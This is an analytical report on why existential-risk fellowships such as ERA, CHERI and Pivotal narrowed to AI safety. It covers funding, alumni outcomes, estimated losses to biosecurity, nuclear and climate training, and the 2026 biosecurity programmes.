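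The closest comparison between a mixed fellowship and an AI one is ERA in Cambridge. Open Philanthropy first awarded it £815,760 for 2023, to cover every existential risk, and £809,000 for 2024, to cover AI alone, according to Good Ventures' *Existential Risk Alliance* (2024). In April 2025 the funder revised the awards to £661,720 and £611,738. That is about $26,500 for each of the 31 fellows in 2023 and $27,400 for each of the 28 in 2024. ERA therefore gained almost nothing financially in its first year as an AI programme. It might have received less if it had kept the other risks, but we can't tell from these two awards.

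ERA's next grant, £1,876,458, was more than twice its original award for 2024, mostly because it paid for two fellowships instead of one. It also paid for a conference on technical AI governance. Even if the conference had cost nothing, the grant would have provided about £938,000 per fellowship, only 16 per cent more than the original award.

Smaller funders mattered most to MATS and CHERI. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for CHERI's first summer and the stipends of MATS's 2022 scholars. More recently, MATS thanked the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy, as well as Coefficient Giving, for donations it needed to run its coming programmes.

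### What could a mixed programme still apply for?

CERI's 2022 grant came from a general call for outreach projects that Open Philanthropy had opened the year before. In August 2024 two members of its capacity-building team replaced that call with a specialised one for AI and a broader one for programmes and events.

In *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* (2024), Rose and Bergal offered money for work that brought new people into reducing these risks, supported those already doing so, or improved public discussion. They defined "transformative" AI as progress that would change civilisation at least as much as the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution did. Projects could include fellowships, courses, conferences, local groups, documentaries, careers advice and shared offices. They named MATS as an example of a training programme they had funded.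 They did not want to fund research itself through this call, although they accepted that training programmes often produce some.

Within AI, Rose and Bergal called for people to work on governance, computer security, forecasting and economics as well as alignment. They suggested that computer security might be more neglected than alignment because they had already funded several alignment programmes. Coefficient Giving still keeps the call open.

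The broader call, Coefficient Giving's *Funding for programs and events on global catastrophic risk*, is also open. It covers global catastrophic risk in general, biosecurity, effective altruism and forecasting, among other subjects, and lists a summer camp for Brazilian students interested in existential risk as a past example. A fellowship like CERI's could therefore still apply. The funder prefers AI programmes to use the AI call but tells applicants their choice is unlikely to affect the outcome.

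It is less clear what funding an organiser could get for nuclear or climate work alone. The broader call names neither field. It gives preference to subjects within the funder's focus areas for catastrophic risk, or similar to work it has already funded in those areas. In 2025 Open Philanthropy listed these areas as biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, forecasting, capacity building and AI. A nuclear stream within a general fellowship probably had a better chance of funding than a fellowship only on nuclear risk. The broader call also covers only programmes and events. The founder of a magazine about AI risk could apply through the AI call, but the founder of one about existential risk would have to use the team's general application form.

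XLab's 2025 grant shows that the team did not apply the division between the calls strictly. The grant came through the AI call, although XLab still accepted projects on pathogens and nuclear weapons that summer. It totalled $380,800, of which Chicago received $244,728 and BERI the rest. The total was 26 per cent more than XLab had received in 2024, so keeping projects outside AI had not reduced its funding.

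The grant notes for 2023 and 2024 described a fellowship on reducing existential risks and did not mention AI, while the 2025 note put AI first. A year later XLab advertised "AI Safety Opportunities" and dropped pathogens and climate. XLab is unlikely to have made these changes to please the funder, because it gave up biosecurity, one of the funder's focus areas, and kept nuclear weapons, which were not one.

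### Did the funder cause the narrowing?

The AI call came too late to explain the changes in Cambridge and Switzerland. CHERI was recruiting staff for AI and biosecurity by February 2024, and ERA closed applications for its first AI-only fellowship on 5 April. Rose and Bergal did not publish the AI call until 14 August.

ERA's own grant could have influenced the change, but its date is uncertain. Good Ventures dates it to January 2024, about two months before ERA advertised the AI fellowship, while Open Philanthropy refers to "our April 2024 support" in its note on the next grant. If January is right, ERA had settled on an AI fellowship with its funder before telling applicants. With an April grant, the money may have followed the announcement. Neither date is evidence of who first proposed dropping the other risks, because the funder publishes a grant's purpose only after approving the application.

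The Swiss grants are better evidence against direct pressure. In March 2024 the funder gave Pivotal Research money for research on global catastrophic risks, and the published terms did not restrict it to AI. Pivotal had already chosen to cover only AI and biosecurity that summer. The funder used the same general wording in November, shortly before Pivotal narrowed biosecurity to AIxBio. The published terms would have allowed Pivotal to take a fellow who wanted to study nuclear winter, but Pivotal had chosen to exclude that topic.

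Organisers can also respond to what they expect a funder to want. Asya Bergal wrote in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026) that by March 2026 the capacity-building team was "mostly focused on AI", although it was still responsible for catastrophic risks in general. The team had 11 staff and gave away more than $150 million in 2025. The director of a small charity that must renew its main grant every year can notice this preference without being told. If the director then narrows the programme before applying, it looks as if the funder simply approved a decision the director made independently.

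The published grants are also an incomplete record because they include only successful applications. They would not show a mixed fellowship that the funder rejected, or one whose organisers never applied because they expected a refusal. ERA's and Pivotal's drafts and correspondence from the winter of 2023–24 would be much more informative than more lists of awards.

The funder did support some biosecurity training in Cambridge. It gave £27,363 to the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub, partly for an introductory course, according to a list in Open Philanthropy's *Giving What We Can General Support*. That was about a thirtieth of the original award to ERA for its AI fellowship. A part-time course costs far less than housing 30 people for a summer, so the difference doesn't show how the funder ranked the two fields. Still, a student in Cambridge could get a funded introduction to biosecurity but not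 a funded summer of work on it.

Funding and jobs are also hard to separate, because the same funder pays for many of the jobs. In a recruiting post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient Giving staff member wrote that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year and could fund dozens or hundreds of people to work full-time. A recruiter has reason to make the job sound important, but when the funder expands AI organisations, it does create jobs, and those jobs give training programmes a reason to concentrate on AI.

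### Where did MATS alumni go?

MATS says in an announcement that about 80 per cent of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security, and about 10 per cent have co-founded a company or other organisation in the field. Another version of the announcement limits both figures to people who finished before 2025. That limit is sensible because recent fellows may still be in the programme's extension, which now lasts six to 12 months and accepts about three quarters of each cohort.

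In the first half of 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts, and 72 of them (46 per cent) replied. Of those, 78 per cent were working on alignment, but only 49 per cent had a job or internship in the field. The other 29 per cent were doing research independently. Independent researchers often live on short grants, and one respondent, who had applied for AI safety posts for years, found living that way too stressful to continue.

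More than half of the alumni did not answer the survey, so the share of all alumni who worked on alignment could have been anywhere from about 36 per cent, if none of the non-respondents did, to about 90 per cent, if all of them did. The true share seems likely to be in the upper half of that range, because scholars had already committed to AI before they applied, although people with good news are probably more willing to report it.

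MATS's latest survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents, about 28 per cent of the 446 people MATS had supported by early 2026. MATS breaks down the answers of 106 respondents from the fourth cohort onwards. Between 83 and 100 per cent of each group were at an AI safety organisation, or about 95 per cent overall.

That result is too favourable to rely on. MATS's commentary puts the share at 50 to 80 per cent or more. The same breakdown places about four fifths of respondents at frontier AI companies, so the categories must overlap heavily or contain errors. Nearly a third of the 106 respondents came from the summer 2025 cohort, which had only just finished. MATS warns that successful, engaged alumni were more likely to respond and treats the survey as an upper bound.

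The survey is more useful on how MATS helped its alumni. They most often mentioned better research or technical skills (32 people), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from their mentor (21). Although skills came first, the other three answers together drew more than twice as many mentions, and MATS concluded that connections and credentials mattered more than skills. All three help someone get hired without necessarily making them a better researcher.

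### Why is a first job easier to get in AI?

No comparable survey covers people who trained in nuclear, climate or biological risk, so any comparison has to start from how the fields recruit.

An AI safety fellowship is partly a long job interview. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that organisations trusted direct experience of working with a candidate, or a strong reference from a colleague they knew, more than qualifications or publications. MATS mentors often work at organisations that hire. Bergal describes someone who did MATS at Redwood Research, a small AI safety organisation, took time off university to stay on, and has worked there since. A professor who supervises a summer project on arms control can recommend the student for a doctorate but usually has no job to offer.

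New organisations have also supplied jobs. Marius Hobbhahn paused a doctorate, went through MATS in early 2023 and then founded Apollo Research, because nobody seemed to be testing AI systems for the kind of deception that worried Hobbhahn most. Apollo hires researchers, and Hobbhahn now mentors for MATS. Alumni who start organisations can therefore create some of the openings for a training programme's later cohorts. New graduates are much less likely to found organisations in nuclear policy, which has long-established institutions.

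Formal qualifications are also less of an obstacle in AI safety. In the 2024 survey, 40 per cent of MATS alumni had no degree above a bachelor's. Someone with a computer can experiment on a publicly available AI model and post the results within weeks, giving employers something to judge. Just over two thirds of the alumni had published alignment research, most often as a post on the discussion site LessWrong. Laboratory biology requires years of training and suitable facilities, and many government jobs on nuclear weapons require citizenship and a security clearance. Climate research has far more jobs than AI safety, but it usually expects a doctorate, and few of its employers recruit people specifically to study the collapse of civilisation.

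Biosecurity has the added problem of secrecy. Experts avoid describing the most dangerous possibilities because the details could help an attacker. A newcomer may therefore struggle to learn which threats matter most, and a cautious mentor may keep the most important questions out of a summer project. Even good work may have to stay unpublished, so the fellow has less to show an employer. Organisers also have reason to recruit carefully, which makes a large open programme harder to run.

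But much biosecurity work doesn't depend on dangerous details. Engineers can design better masks or improve ventilation without knowing how to make a pathogen, and logistics specialists can plan how to distribute equipment. Secrecy is a reason to vet applicants and choose projects carefully, but not a good reason to close a whole biosecurity stream.

AI safety had also become harder to enter by late 2025. People interviewed by MATS said that many juniors wanted to join, but organisations lacked senior researchers to supervise them and so chose only those who needed little help. Some managers found a three-month project too short to identify people who could work independently. AI companies gave many of the jobs putting safety research into products to engineers they already employed. Interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years as AI took over more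 of it. The most common gap among AI governance candidates was direct experience of government, much the same obstacle that beginners face in nuclear policy.

Even in AI, some people do more than one fellowship. Christopher Clay examined the profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes and found that 11 per cent had gone on to another fellowship. The share was 20 per cent for ERA (17 of 84 people) and 7 per cent for MATS. Clay concluded that ERA was more of a feeder programme than its reputation suggested. Some fellows went on to the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had 13 links with ERA. Clay found no more than that between any other two programmes. ERA's description of AI as a field where beginners could make a difference may still have been right in 2024, even though a fifth of these fellows went on to more training.

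### Would they have found the jobs anyway?

The easier it is for fellows to find work, the more likely some would have found it without the fellowship. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, only 8 per cent of those who answered about their job applications said the programme had not contributed to their progress. About 78 per cent of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. The second figure includes people who answered only "possibly", and people who have just spent months in a programme are poor judges of what they would have done otherwise. Clay regarded the counterfactual effect as the hardest question about fellowships and asked readers for ideas on how to measure it.

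Bergal offers broader evidence that training and outreach change careers. In 2023 the funder's team surveyed 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and asked them to name the four most important influences on their careers. Sixty per cent named a programme or organisation that the team funded. University groups came first, at 25 per cent. Only six people named MATS, which was then less than two years old. The survey left out people who attended the same groups but chose other work, so it cannot show how often the programmes succeed. But it suggests that many people choose their field before they reach a specialised fellowship.

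Ryan Kidd, for example, moved from climate activism to modelling nuclear winter, and then to AI after reading *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk. Kidd joined the MATS trial only after that. MATS clearly affected what Kidd did next, but it had no part in the decision to stop working on the other risks.

The shortage of supervisors strengthens Futerman's point that a fellow may take a job that somebody almost as good would otherwise have got. An organisation that can supervise only two new researchers won't hire a third, however well trained, so a programme can place all its fellows and still add very few people to the field.

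Founders are the main exception, because a new organisation creates jobs. One respondent to the 2024 survey said that Apollo would not exist without MATS. If that is right, founding Apollo may have added more to AI safety than dozens of ordinary placements, and a programme's value may depend more on a few founders than on the 80 per cent who find work.

Trainees in the fields that ERA dropped also need jobs, so a funder who wanted more people working on nuclear risk would have to pay for some of those jobs as well as the summer fellowships.

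## What did biosecurity, nuclear and climate work lose?

No published study appears to have measured what these fields lost when the fellowships turned to AI. The 2022 survey stopped at the end of the summer, and ERA's alumni stories cover a few people whom its staff chose. By a rough estimate, biosecurity lost between a fraction of one person and six people for each year without the Cambridge and Swiss places, in a field of perhaps 160 people. Nuclear policy may have lost about as many, but people can enter that field in plenty of other ways. Research on the most extreme climate outcomes probably lost the most relative to its size.

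When a fellowship narrows to AI safety, the fields it drops lose training places. Some people who would have worked on pandemics or nuclear war go into AI instead, and mentors and organisers may follow them. Specialised programmes can make up part of the loss by training people whom the general fellowships no longer accept. Adding the losses together would count some people twice. For example, a biologist who joins an AI fellowship because the biosecurity stream has closed would be counted both as a lost trainee and as a person diverted to AI.

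### How many places disappeared?

In 2022, CERI listed talks by 21 fellows, 15 of them outside the AI streams. Like Rautenbach, Jim Buhler worked on AI outside those streams. As a fellow in the miscellaneous stream, he studied conflict and cooperation between AI systems.

The last mixed cohorts were in 2023. ERA accepted 31 fellows that year, and Futerman's figure of five climate fellows is the only firm number for a single stream. CHERI planned another eight-week fellowship that summer, so the 21 places it offered in 2022 are a reasonable guide to its size. That gives an estimated 52 places, which the table divides in two ways. The first allocates them in proportion to each field's share of ERA's 2023 applications. The second assumes that ERA split its places equally between its six streams and that CHERI's fellows had the same mix of interests as CERI's 21 fellows.

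| Field | CERI 2022, from its list | ERA and CHERI, in proportion to applications | ERA split equally, CHERI like CERI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| Nuclear | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Climate | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| Miscellaneous | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| All fields except AI | 15 | 28 | 36 |

The last two totals differ by one because of rounding. The lower total is probably more accurate, because von Knebel remembered the AI fellows as by far the largest group.

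So the two programmes offered around 30 places a year outside AI. This estimate leaves out Stanford, which kept its subjects but stopped taking outsiders, and Chicago, which dropped pathogens and climate only in 2026. It also assumes that the mixed fellowships would have stayed the same size. ERA's 2025 grant paid for two fellowships, so ERA might have offered twice as many places in the other fields if it had kept every subject.

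The AI programmes still took a few people whose work overlapped with the fields they had dropped. Tina Wünn, who had a biology degree and had worked on biosecurity policy, joined ERA's first AI-only cohort to study how countries in the Global South could govern AI tools for biology. ERA would not have admitted someone with the same background who wanted to work on ventilation.

### From places to people

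Biosecurity is the only one of the three fields with a usable head count. Chris Bakerlee, of Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team, counted about 160 people worldwide working full-time to reduce existential risk from biology. The figure comes from a list of ten projects that needed people to run them, which the newsletter *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026) mentions among the team's recent posts.

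Bakerlee's count of 160 leaves out people who spend only part of their time on biosecurity, and those whose work helps somewhat but isn't directly aimed at the problem. Most vaccine researchers and hospital epidemiologists would therefore be excluded, though they might matter a great deal in a real pandemic. The count does include everyone at organisations devoted to the problem, even staff who care more about ordinary outbreaks.

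Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads the same team, gave a lower figure in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025. He said that fewer than 100 people worked full-time on strategies that would cover the worst cases. Both figures are rough, and Snyder-Beattie's definition sounds narrower, since a person can work full-time on preventing an attack without planning for how to survive one. The 60 per cent difference is therefore not a reliable measure of a year's growth, though part of it may be real. The AI team at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tripled its headcount in 2025, according to Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*.

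To convert lost places into lost people, we need to know how many fellows would have stayed in biosecurity and how many of those would not have entered it without a fellowship. Two of CERI's six biosecurity fellows from 2022 now work on AI, so at most four of the six, or 67 per cent, stayed. A pessimistic estimate might be 20 per cent. We have no data on the second number, so the range has to be wide. The table shows how many people biosecurity loses for each year in which neither programme offers its 8 to 11 places.

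| | 20% stay in biosecurity | 67% stay in biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of those who stay needed the fellowship | 0.3–0.4 people | 1.1–1.5 people |
| 80% of those who stay needed the fellowship | 1.3–1.8 people | 4.3–5.9 people |

The figures range from 0.2 per cent to just under 4 per cent of Bakerlee's 160 people. If the field had 100 people, the highest would be about 6 per cent.

Most of this range comes from the assumption about the share of fellows who needed the fellowship. Raising that share from 20 to 80 per cent quadruples the estimated loss, while changing the share who stay makes it a little over three times as large. The number of places matters much less. Even a small follow-up of rejected biosecurity applicants would therefore improve the estimate far more than a perfect list of fellows by field.

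The actual gap was also shorter for biosecurity than for the other fields. ERA had no general biosecurity stream in the summers of 2024 and 2025, but Pivotal kept one until the summer of 2025, and several programmes were adding biosecurity again by 2026. The field lost perhaps 13 to 16 places over those two summers. On the same assumptions, that is a loss of between 0.5 and 9 people in total.

Nine would be a serious loss in so small a field, especially in its smallest areas. By Bakerlee's count, only about ten people work full-time on policy for mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules. Immune systems might fail to recognise such organisms. The organisers of a new biodefence fellowship think fewer than 30 may work on protecting people if prevention fails. One more capable person would be a noticeable addition to either group.

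But Bakerlee thought the field most lacked people with good judgement who would take charge of a project and finish it, rather than trained researchers, and that most projects did not require a biology background. An undergraduate who has spent ten weeks comparing disease surveillance methods is still at least some years away from being able to run a national stockpile of masks. So the fellowships closed too recently to explain much of the shortage Bakerlee described in 2026, and their absence may matter more around 2030.

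The same calculation gives a loss of up to about five people a year for nuclear work and about four for climate. The nuclear figure is probably too high. Futerman said that three quarters of one field's 2022 fellows had moved to AI. If that field was nuclear, no more than one in four stayed, and the upper limit for nuclear work falls below two people a year.

### What became of the other fellows?

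ERA's published alumni stories now contain much less information about the other fields. In October 2023, ERA profiled six former fellows, two of whom worked on risks other than AI. By 2025, ERA described itself as a programme for future leaders in AI safety and governance, and the two alumni it featured had both worked on AI governance. The 27 alumni named on ERA's current page all work on AI, so the page leaves out any fellow who stayed in biosecurity, however successful.

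The two who dropped out of view were Sarah Weiler and Ximena, whose surname ERA did not give. Weiler was taking a master's degree in international relations at a Danish university when one of CERI's organisers mentioned the fellowship to her. Her project surveyed approaches to reducing nuclear risk. CSER and ALLFED, which works on feeding people after a catastrophe, later invited her to take part in a joint nuclear project. She thought the invitation would have been very unlikely without the fellowship. She worked full-time at the European Commission, so she could give the nuclear field only some of her time, and a head count like Bakerlee's would have missed her.

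Ximena had studied geography and was finishing a master's in risk analysis. Her 2023 project compared existential-risk research, which is mostly about hazards, with research on ordinary disasters, which focuses more on who is vulnerable. She hoped to work on catastrophic climate risk. She was already heading towards a career in disaster research, so the fellowship probably influenced which disasters she studied more than whether she entered the field.

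Some fellows needed even less introduction to their field. Jack O'Doherty was already writing a doctorate on American nuclear strategy at Leicester when he took part in 2023, according to Trinity College. He called the fellowship a tremendous opportunity, and it may well have improved his work, but he would have stayed in nuclear studies even if ERA had turned him down.

The biosecurity fellows' careers are harder to classify. Oscar Delaney and Hanna Pálya studied DNA screening together in 2022, and both worked for ERA the following year. Delaney ran its biosecurity stream before moving to AI policy, and Pálya was community manager. Futerman and von Knebel also joined the staff, so at least four of the 15 fellows outside the AI streams were helping to run the fellowship a year later.

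Claire Dennis is the clearest case of someone moving from climate to AI. She had represented Princeton at a UN climate conference, but had moved to AI by the time she began the ERA fellowship in 2023. ERA still had a climate stream then, so she did not switch for lack of a climate option. After the fellowship she worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and then Microsoft.

The same is true of Delaney and Hamza Chaudhry, who both had biosecurity places in 2022 and now work on AI. A mixed fellowship may have made such moves more likely by introducing fellows from other fields to people who worked on AI. At an arms control centre, they would have met mostly arms control specialists. Closing the nuclear stream could therefore have kept a few people in the nuclear field, if they found another way into it.

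Whether a move to AI is a loss overall depends on how the risks compare. In *Ajeya's Quick takes*, Ajeya Cotra put the existential risk from AI at about 20 to 30 per cent and from biology at 1 to 3 per cent, but thought that some generalists in effective altruism should probably move from AI to biosecurity because it was much more neglected. Snyder-Beattie, who gave the same range for biology, put a similar argument to Wiblin. Neither was discussing the fellowships, but if they are right, an organiser could consider AI ten times as dangerous as pandemics and still want the next trainee to work on pandemics.

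### Mentors and organisers

Biosecurity, nuclear and climate work lost more fellowship places than mentors. In 2022, CERI's 12 fellows in these fields had 12 mentors between them, most of whom gave weekly advice alongside other jobs. Lalitha Sundaram, for example, was a researcher at CSER. The mentors did not have to leave their fields when ERA stopped sending fellows, but the programme no longer introduced keen junior researchers to them.

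Organisers were more exposed. In 2023 the former CERI fellowship had four research managers outside its AI streams, for biosecurity, nuclear security, climate and miscellaneous projects, and they lost those jobs when those streams closed. A research manager met every promising applicant in a field and knew who might supervise them. An organisation that wanted to restart a nuclear stream would have to rebuild that knowledge.

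Experienced people have also moved. Christina Krawec, a former International Atomic Energy Agency specialist, now manages AI governance research at ERA. Losing her may have hurt the nuclear field more than losing several undergraduates, but there is no sign that ERA's 2024 decision caused her move.

### Where else can a beginner train?

Biosecurity has several programmes, though most expect more experience than CERI did. Hertz Foundation's *Biosecurity Resources and Opportunities*, a list from a 2025 meeting, includes these:

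- **Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity**, at Johns Hopkins: ten months part-time, for graduate students and people early in their careers.
- **Fellowship for Ending Bioweapons Programs**, at the Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington think tank: up to a year of paid independent research, without moving to Washington.
- **Mid-Career Biodefense Bootcamp**, also at the Council: an online course and two days in person.
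- **Horizon Fellowship**: up to two years in a federal agency, congressional office or think tank, working on AI, biotechnology or other new technologies.
- **AAAS Science & Technology Policy Fellowships**: a year in the US government for scientists and engineers, in biosecurity among many other subjects.

Open Philanthropy, the main funder of the existential-risk initiatives, has paid for a similar scheme that placed 15 people in Washington to work on AI or biosecurity policy. One of the biosecurity fellows had been a programme officer at the National Academies and was already studying for a doctorate in health security.

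Brown University's programme shows how much more experienced these fellows can be. Its first class had eight scientists, who kept their own jobs while spending half their time for a year working inside organisations such as vaccine funders. One of them, the genomic epidemiologist Edyth Parker, worked on DNA screening, the same subject as Delaney and Pálya. According to Brown University School of Public Health's *Safeguarding the Future*, she interviewed more than 40 scientists, company leaders and regulators in 15 African countries about it, and her team presented the results at a meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention. An undergraduate could not have done that in ten weeks, but Parker already had a doctorate and a career in epidemiology, so the programme did not have to persuade a newcomer to try the field.

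Of the three fields, nuclear policy has the closest substitute for the Cambridge summer programme. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California took 12 undergraduates in summer 2022, according to its *2022 Summer Program Fellows*. They attended lectures on disarmament and arms control, helped with the centre's research and did their own projects under a mentor. Twelve places is probably at least as many as ERA and CHERI together gave to nuclear work.

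The Federation of American Scientists started a smaller fellowship in 2023. Its *New Voices on Nuclear Weapons Fellowship* lists four fellows, who each wrote a research project with a senior expert between May and August. The federation has since advertised a summer bootcamp for 2025 (*Global Risk*). The College of William & Mary in Virginia has a student fellowship on how new technologies affect conflict, especially between nuclear powers. It studied quantum computing in 2022 and anti-satellite weapons in 2023, and its nuclear policy students spent the summer of 2024 on AI and nuclear weapons (NukeLab's *Emerging Technology Fellows*).

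After that, the nuclear field has further steps that the existential-risk initiatives never offered, so a student who becomes interested in deterrence at 20 can find programmes to apply for at 22, 25 and 30. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, runs a yearly class for younger nuclear specialists. Its *Class of 2023* includes an Air Force captain who helps to operate nuclear missiles. The Stanton Foundation's *Stanton Nuclear Security Fellows Seminar* (2024) includes a doctoral student at Harvard's Belfer Center who was writing about limited nuclear use. The Physicists Coalition for Nuclear Threat Reduction offers scientists a Next-Generation Fellowship, which one physicist held before joining CISAC, SERI's parent centre at Stanford.

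Climate has a great many degrees and research posts, but little that resembles what CERI was trying to teach. CERI's *Climate change overview* gave the stream's goal as developing a field of research on existential and global catastrophic risk from climate change, so CERI evidently thought the field hardly existed. The nearest specialised programme may be the Climate and Security Fellowship in Washington. According to *CCS Welcomes 2023-2024 Class of the Climate and Security Fellowship* (Hugh, 2023), it had 12 mid-career fellows that year and dealt with the role of climate change in American security and foreign policy. That is useful training for a diplomat or defence planner, but it would not teach a 21-year-old how to study whether extreme warming could cause civilisation to collapse.

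### Does anyone else teach the worst cases?

Nandini Shiralkar, ERA's founder, told Trinity College that people thinking about global risks tend to overlook the "tail end", where all of humanity is in danger. Most of the alternative programmes describe their subjects in other terms, such as preparedness, nonproliferation, deterrence and national security, and none of the descriptions mentions human extinction.

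Ordinary biosecurity and nuclear programmes do not exclude the extreme cases either. One of the four mentors at the Federation of American Scientists was Alan Robock, a climate scientist known for research on nuclear winter. The reading list from the Hertz Foundation's meeting includes a paper on mirror life and another on protecting civilisation from catastrophic pandemics. So a motivated fellow could work on extreme cases in these programmes. CERI's fellows did not have to seek them out, because CERI expected every project to have some bearing on extinction or permanent collapse.

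In Bakerlee's experience, public health experts have treated engineered pathogens as a low priority or outside their remit, while specialists in biological weapons worry about them but have often been reluctant to consider effects far beyond a battlefield. If this is accurate, a larger conventional biosecurity field would not automatically produce people who study the worst cases. However, this is one person's impression, and Bakerlee's job is to fund work on those cases.

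Secrecy had made worst-case biosecurity hard to teach even before the fellowships narrowed. A commenter in the EA Forum discussion *AIxBio looks pretty bad and it would be great to see more* blamed the lack of good routes into this work mainly on secrecy, and another participant agreed that it had "smothered" training. Bakerlee also came to think the field had been too cautious. ERA's decision therefore added to an existing shortage.

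### People who know more than one risk

The mixed fellowships also produced researchers who could compare risks or study how one affects another. Specialised programmes are a poor substitute, because each is built on the assumption that its subject is the right one. The AI fellowships train people to work on the overlaps between AI and biology or computer security, but not to consider how a nuclear war would affect a world already short of food because of climate change.

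Projects that belonged to no single field lost the most. CERI's *Miscellaneous and meta x-risk overview* argued that many worthwhile subjects for a summer's research fell outside its four main risks. There are no departments for miscellaneous existential risks, whereas a climate researcher turned away from Cambridge could at least look for a climate department.

The harm this does is hard to judge, because ERA did not test whether fellows who had worked alongside people from other fields later produced better work. ERA noted in its review of the 2023 programme that early-career researchers could find little training anywhere in good methods for studying existential risk. Ending the mixed fellowship made that shortage worse, though perhaps not by much, because ERA had had little success in teaching those methods.

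Cambridge's new master's degree, Chicago's undergraduate class and Stanford's summer fellowship still cover several risks together. The Cambridge degree alone has almost as many places as the 31 that ERA offered across several risks, but it takes a year, whereas ERA paid people for eight weeks.

People outside these universities have few other sources of help. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank that studies many of the risks together, gave free advice in 2022. Of the people who contacted it, 17 were interested in global catastrophic risk in general, more than in any single topic, though AI work was split across several topics. Seven were interested in biosecurity and five in nuclear security. The institute's *Summary of the 2022 Advising and Collaboration Program* lists 22 introductions and 54 advising calls, which can help people choose a subject but don't give them a summer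 of practice.

The AI fellowships could cheaply replace part of what the mixed fellowship offered. Many of ERA's talks in 2023 took place online at almost no cost, and people from the Swiss and Chicago programmes and from groups in Latin America attended some of them without making them worse. ERA's reviewers suggested offering such events to a much wider audience. The AI fellowships could hold a few joint talks on nuclear war, pandemics and climate without funding extra fellows, and AI researchers would hear from people who had spent decades on those risks. The talks would not train specialists in those risks, and ERA doubted that people would gain as much from them without the conversations that followed in the office.

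### Did the established fields need these fellowships?

Nuclear policy as a whole probably lost little. It had universities, government careers and research centres long before CERI existed, and the fellowships offered only a handful of nuclear places each summer. Some of the fellows were already in the field, and others soon left for AI. The loss may have been greater for neglected topics such as nuclear winter, although the Federation of American Scientists and Chicago still train a few people for those.

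For climate, the same argument relies on too large an estimate of the field. Thousands of people study climate change, and they didn't need seven or eight fellowship places a year, but CERI set out to build the field that studies whether climate change could cause the collapse of civilisation. Very few people work on that question, so even two or three more researchers might have been a large proportional gain, although they would also have needed somebody to employ them.

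Biosecurity falls somewhere in between. It has good programmes for people with a degree and some experience, and it lost the Cambridge and Swiss places for at most two summers. But so few people specialise in its worst-case scenarios that five more would have mattered. The established programmes also tend to recruit people who have already chosen biosecurity, so a second-year student who was curious about pandemics but unsure about a career in them lost more than the field did.

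## Why did the programmes return to biosecurity but not to nuclear or climate risk?

Biosecurity came back in 2026 mainly because organisers had begun to see biological threats as part of the danger from AI. It also had a funder that wanted to spend faster and, in Cambridge, a small group that had kept the subject going after ERA dropped it. Nuclear weapons are also linked to AI, but nobody seems to have pressed these programmes to include them. Extreme climate change has much weaker links to AI.

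### The three programmes

Sandy Hickson, a genetics doctoral student, and Grace Braithwaite, a former NHS doctor, founded the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub in November 2023, the same winter that ERA narrowed its focus to AI. For two years they organised a reading group, talks and a one-day symposium. By late 2025 they had more project ideas than they had time for, and Coefficient Giving agreed to fund a full-time post, which Braithwaite took.

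In an account of the six months that followed, Grace Braithwaite (2026) wrote that one gap kept coming up: there were no fellowships for people who wanted to learn biosecurity or try it out. The Cambridge fellowship had filled that gap until 2023. The Hub knew people in biosecurity, and ERA had an office and years of experience with fellowships, so they started an AIxBio fellowship together.

The table draws on the calls for applications from ERA, Pivotal (2026) and MATS.

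| | ERA and the Hub | Pivotal | MATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme | AIxBiosecurity fellowship | Frontier Biodefense Fellowship | biosecurity track |
| First run, 2026 | 26 January to 20 March | 3 August to 2 October | 28 September to 4 December |
| Length | 8 weeks | 9 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Places | no figure in the call | at least 20 | no figure for the track |
| Stipend | £5,250 | £6,000 to £8,000 | $5,000 a month |
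| Mentors | from AI and biosecurity teams | 17, mostly from biosecurity organisations | seven groups at launch |

All three also helped with housing and travel. ERA and Pivotal did not name their donors in these calls, and MATS (2026) described itself only as philanthropically funded. Coefficient Giving has supported all three organisations before, and its employees mentor fellows at Pivotal and MATS, so it probably paid for at least some of the new places.

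Only ERA's programme has reported results. According to Braithwaite, around half of the first cohort had biosecurity jobs by about May, which is quick given that the fellowship ended in late March. Braithwaite did not say how large the cohort was or how many fellows already had such jobs when they arrived. ERA had also aimed the programme partly at doctoral students and professionals from neighbouring fields, who should find work more easily than CERI's undergraduates. The result is encouraging but doesn't show how much the fellowship helped them get those jobs.

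ERA ran the fellowship again for ten weeks from 6 July, at the same weekly pay, according to EBRC's *Internship at Cambridge Biosecurity Hub* (2026). Pivotal's fellows finished in October and MATS's in December, so it is too early to know where they will end up.

### How much of the work is about AI?

Some of the projects study AI's part in biological danger, for example by testing whether a language model can help a novice grow a virus. Others, such as designing a better mask, would be worth doing even if nobody had invented AI. A project can use AI as a tool and still belong to the second group. For example, software that spots unfamiliar viruses in sewage is useful whether or not AI helped to create the viruses.

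The next table sorts the subjects each programme listed. For MATS, it uses the six research areas in the track's launch description and the eight mentors' streams that MATS described in November.

| Programme | About AI's part in the risk | Could be either | Would matter without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERA and the Hub (4 subjects) | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Pivotal (8 subjects) | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| MATS at launch (6 areas) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
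| MATS in November (8 streams) | 4 | 2 | 2 |

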